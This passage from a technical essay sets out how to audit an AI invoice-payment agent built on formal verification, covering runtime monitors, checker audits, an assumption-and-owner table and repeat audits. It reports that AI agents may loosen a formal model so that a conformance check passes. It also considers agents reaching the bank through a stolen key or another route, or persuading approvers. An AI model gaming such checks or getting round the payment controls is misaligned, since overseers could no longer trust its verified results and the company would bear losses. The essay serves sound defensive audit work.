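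The main difficulty is that agents cheat, perhaps without intent. Specula records what the real system does and requires the formal model to permit it. An agent can pass this check by loosening the model until it permits anything, for instance by letting a server vote for any candidate in an election when the real code forbids it. Specula therefore also checks that the model cannot reach states that break the invariants, which a loosened model usually fails.

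The agents infer the invariants too, from code, documents and past bug reports. Specula correctly adopted a weaker invariant for MongoDB after finding that one setting deliberately offers a weaker guarantee than the textbook protocol. For a payment wrapper, though, an agent might mistake a long-standing fault for a design decision, so the company should write the few most important invariants itself. Specula also searches only within limits of time and depth, so it can find bugs but cannot prove that none remain.

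### Watching whether the assumptions still hold

An assumption about the surroundings can fail after every other audit has finished. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, addresses this for machines such as robots and trains. It derives a monitor from the model that a safety proof relies on, and the monitor compares that model with measurements.

A water tank shows the idea. The tank holds at most m litres and now contains x. Every ε seconds the controller chooses an inflow f of at most (m − x)/ε, so the tank can't overflow before the next decision. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the level. After t seconds, with t no greater than ε, the new level x⁺ should therefore be

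x⁺ = x + f·t

If another pipe leaks into the tank, the measured level will be too high to satisfy the equation, and the monitor can hand control to a backup that closes the valve. Mitsch and Platzer's method also provides a proof that the original safety proof applies to the real system as long as the monitor's conditions hold. Other monitors in ModelPlex check the controller's choices and allow for bounded disturbances, so that the backup can act in time.

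The closest equivalent for payments is to compare the bank statement with the enforcement layer's log every day. Each payment on the statement should match exactly one approved order. If an agent made a payment with a stolen bank key, or a wrapper paid twice, the statement would show a payment without a match. Unlike the water tank's backup, which can act before the tank overflows, this check alerts the company only after the money has gone.

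No sensor checks the most important assumption, that an account belongs to the supplier listed beside it. The company can only watch for signs that the assumption is false, such as a supplier complaining that nobody has paid it. It can give itself more time by holding the first payment to any changed account for a week and writing to the supplier at its old address.

A monitor also can't check an assumption that nobody has written down. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from Nancy Leveson's work on safety, helps people find some of these assumptions. For each action, they ask how harm could follow if the system took it, failed to take it, took it at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late. If they asked what happens when `sendMoney` runs too early, they would find the case where a supplier changes banks and the payment goes out before anyone confirms the new account.

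### Auditing the checker

An auditor can begin by listing everything the checker accepts without proof. In Lean, `sorry` marks a missing proof, and `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Dafny marks unproved assumptions with `assume`, and TACIT's Scala code uses `@assumeSafe`. The auditor should then rerun the whole proof from a clean copy with the slow parts enabled, because the libcrux dispute concerned proofs that the default settings skipped.

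The next step is to add a false statement and confirm that the build fails. IronFleet's build program would not have passed this test. Fonseca and colleagues recommend verifiers that fail safely, so that a crash or an interruption can never look like success.

Proof assistants such as Lean can export a proof for a second checker to examine. The errors found in Lean's kernel in 2026 show why this helps most when the two checkers share no code. Dafny offers less to re-examine because it normally relies on a solver's answer instead of a complete proof. *Testing Dafny* describes a framework that generates random Dafny programs to look for errors in the verifier and in the compilers to C#, Java, Go and JavaScript. Its developers chose testing because verifying these tools could take experts decades. Moon and Varshney's framework runs as Python, which isn't one of those languages, so an auditor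 would need to test Dafny's Python compiler separately.

The other option is to shrink the trusted part. Keel, the verified proof checker for Linux, did this for one component, and SymCert does it for the translation of Cedar policies. An auditor then has less to read, but should still check which program formulates the question given to the trusted part.

### An audit record for the invoice agent

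The results should go in one document that a manager can read. Each row of the table below lists an assumption, somebody responsible for it, the evidence so far, a test the auditor can repeat, and the event that would cause approval to be withdrawn.

| Assumption | Owner | Evidence | Test | Approval ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules cover the harms the company fears | Head of accounts | List of harms, each with a rule or the words "not covered" | Staff who didn't write the rules look for harmful payments that they permit | A loss or near miss breaks no rule |
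| No permitted payment breaks the register or approval rule | Policy engineer | Solver result for the exact policy in force | Run the query again, and ask whether ordinary payments can pass | The policy file changes |
| Only the payment wrapper can reach the bank | Network manager | Firewall settings and a list of programs that hold the bank key | A script inside the sandbox tries to connect | A bank entry has no matching order, or the agent gets a new tool |
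| The bank receives each approved order once, unaltered | Wrapper developer | Results of tests with odd characters and lost confirmations | Repeat them in the bank's test system | The wrapper or the bank's format changes |
| Each account belongs to the supplier beside it | Supplier-records manager | Dated notes of calls to known numbers | The auditor calls suppliers independently | A row is 90 days old, or a supplier reports a missing payment |
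| Approvers read what they approve | Finance director | Time spent on each request, and the share refused | Add a false request to the genuine ones | Somebody approves the false request |
| The helper model keeps no memory | Purchasing manager | Contract and account settings | Put a unique phrase in one request and ask for it in a later one | The provider changes the model or its settings |
| The checker was right | Verification engineer | Tool versions, skipped proofs and a second checker's result | Put a false statement through the build | Developers announce a soundness bug in that version |

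Every row needs one named owner, because when an assumption is assigned to a whole department, often nobody takes responsibility for it. Without the last column, approval continues by default, and people must argue for stopping a system that appears to work.

The evidence is much stronger in some rows than in others. The solver's result covers every payment that the formula can describe, while calls to suppliers cover only the ones the auditor reaches. If 2% of a large register's entries are wrong, the chance that 30 random calls find at least one is

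1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

Raising this to 95% takes about 150 calls. Because a fraudster has to change an entry, the auditor would do better to call every supplier whose account changed since the last audit, and a smaller random sample of the others to catch changes the log missed.

### Who audits, and what the company publishes

The people who wrote a policy are poorly suited to finding what it omits. The auditor should come from outside the project, receive the same fee whatever the result, and be free to choose tests without warning the builders. If the builders used an AI model to write the specification, the auditor should use a different model, or at least not rely only on the same one.

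The data used to test a policy similarly need to be separate from the data used to refine it. *Tether*'s developers refined their policy by running it on benchmark traces and measured false alarms on the same benchmarks. Refining it was reasonable, since nobody writes a workable policy at the first attempt, and they set each task's permissions without looking at the attacks. But the false-alarm rate may be higher on work that the policy's writers have never seen.

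Customers and suppliers can't read the audit record, and some of it would help an attacker. They can read a short statement with a date and a version:

> On 1 December 2026 we proved that version 12 of our policy permits payments only to accounts on our supplier register. We have tested, but not proved, the code that sends orders to the bank. We have not proved that each account belongs to the right supplier. Our staff confirm accounts by telephone every 90 days.

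A marketing department may resist this because it is less impressive than "formally verified payments". But a supplier who reads it knows to expect a phone call and can ask questions if none comes.

### When to audit again

Most changes affect only some rows. A new language model doesn't invalidate the solver's result or any proof about the framework, but it requires new tests of whether the agent can reach the bank by another route, send text that breaks the wrapper, or persuade an approver. A new tool can affect the rules, the network and the wrapper, so it usually needs a larger audit. The company should treat an existing tool as new if it has gained its own AI agent, even if nobody announced the change.

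Formal methods reduce the work in some of these repeat audits. AWS's Cedar Analysis program compares two sets of policies and can report that they allow exactly the same requests or that the new set is more permissive. An auditor who approved version 12 then has to examine only what version 13 newly permits.

Amazon has done something similar for a whole program. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* describes how its engineers spent four years rebuilding the AWS authorisation engine, which decides whether to allow each request and runs about a billion times a second. They used Dafny to make the new engine behave like the old one, and deployed it in 2024 without incident. They can now make the engine faster and prove that customers' permissions still mean the same thing. These proofs guard against accidental changes, but a mistake in the old engine's behaviour would carry over, because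 customers depend on that behaviour.

### When an audit finds nothing

A solver that finds no violations has covered every case in its formula, so only the formula and the solver remain in doubt. If the auditor relies instead on a search that found no bugs, they also have to ask how good the search was.

Two auditors working separately can estimate this if they find some faults. Suppose one finds 12, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second auditor found half of the first one's faults, so that auditor probably finds about half of all faults, which suggests a total of

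12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two auditors have found 16 faults, so about four remain. This calculation uses capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true number of faults is probably higher, because both auditors tend to find the easy ones.

The method gives no estimate when both lists are empty, since the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0. The company then has to plant faults in a copy of the system, as in the contest proposed for checkers, and see what share the auditors find. That share doesn't measure how well they find the kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, such as mistaking a moonrise for a missile attack.
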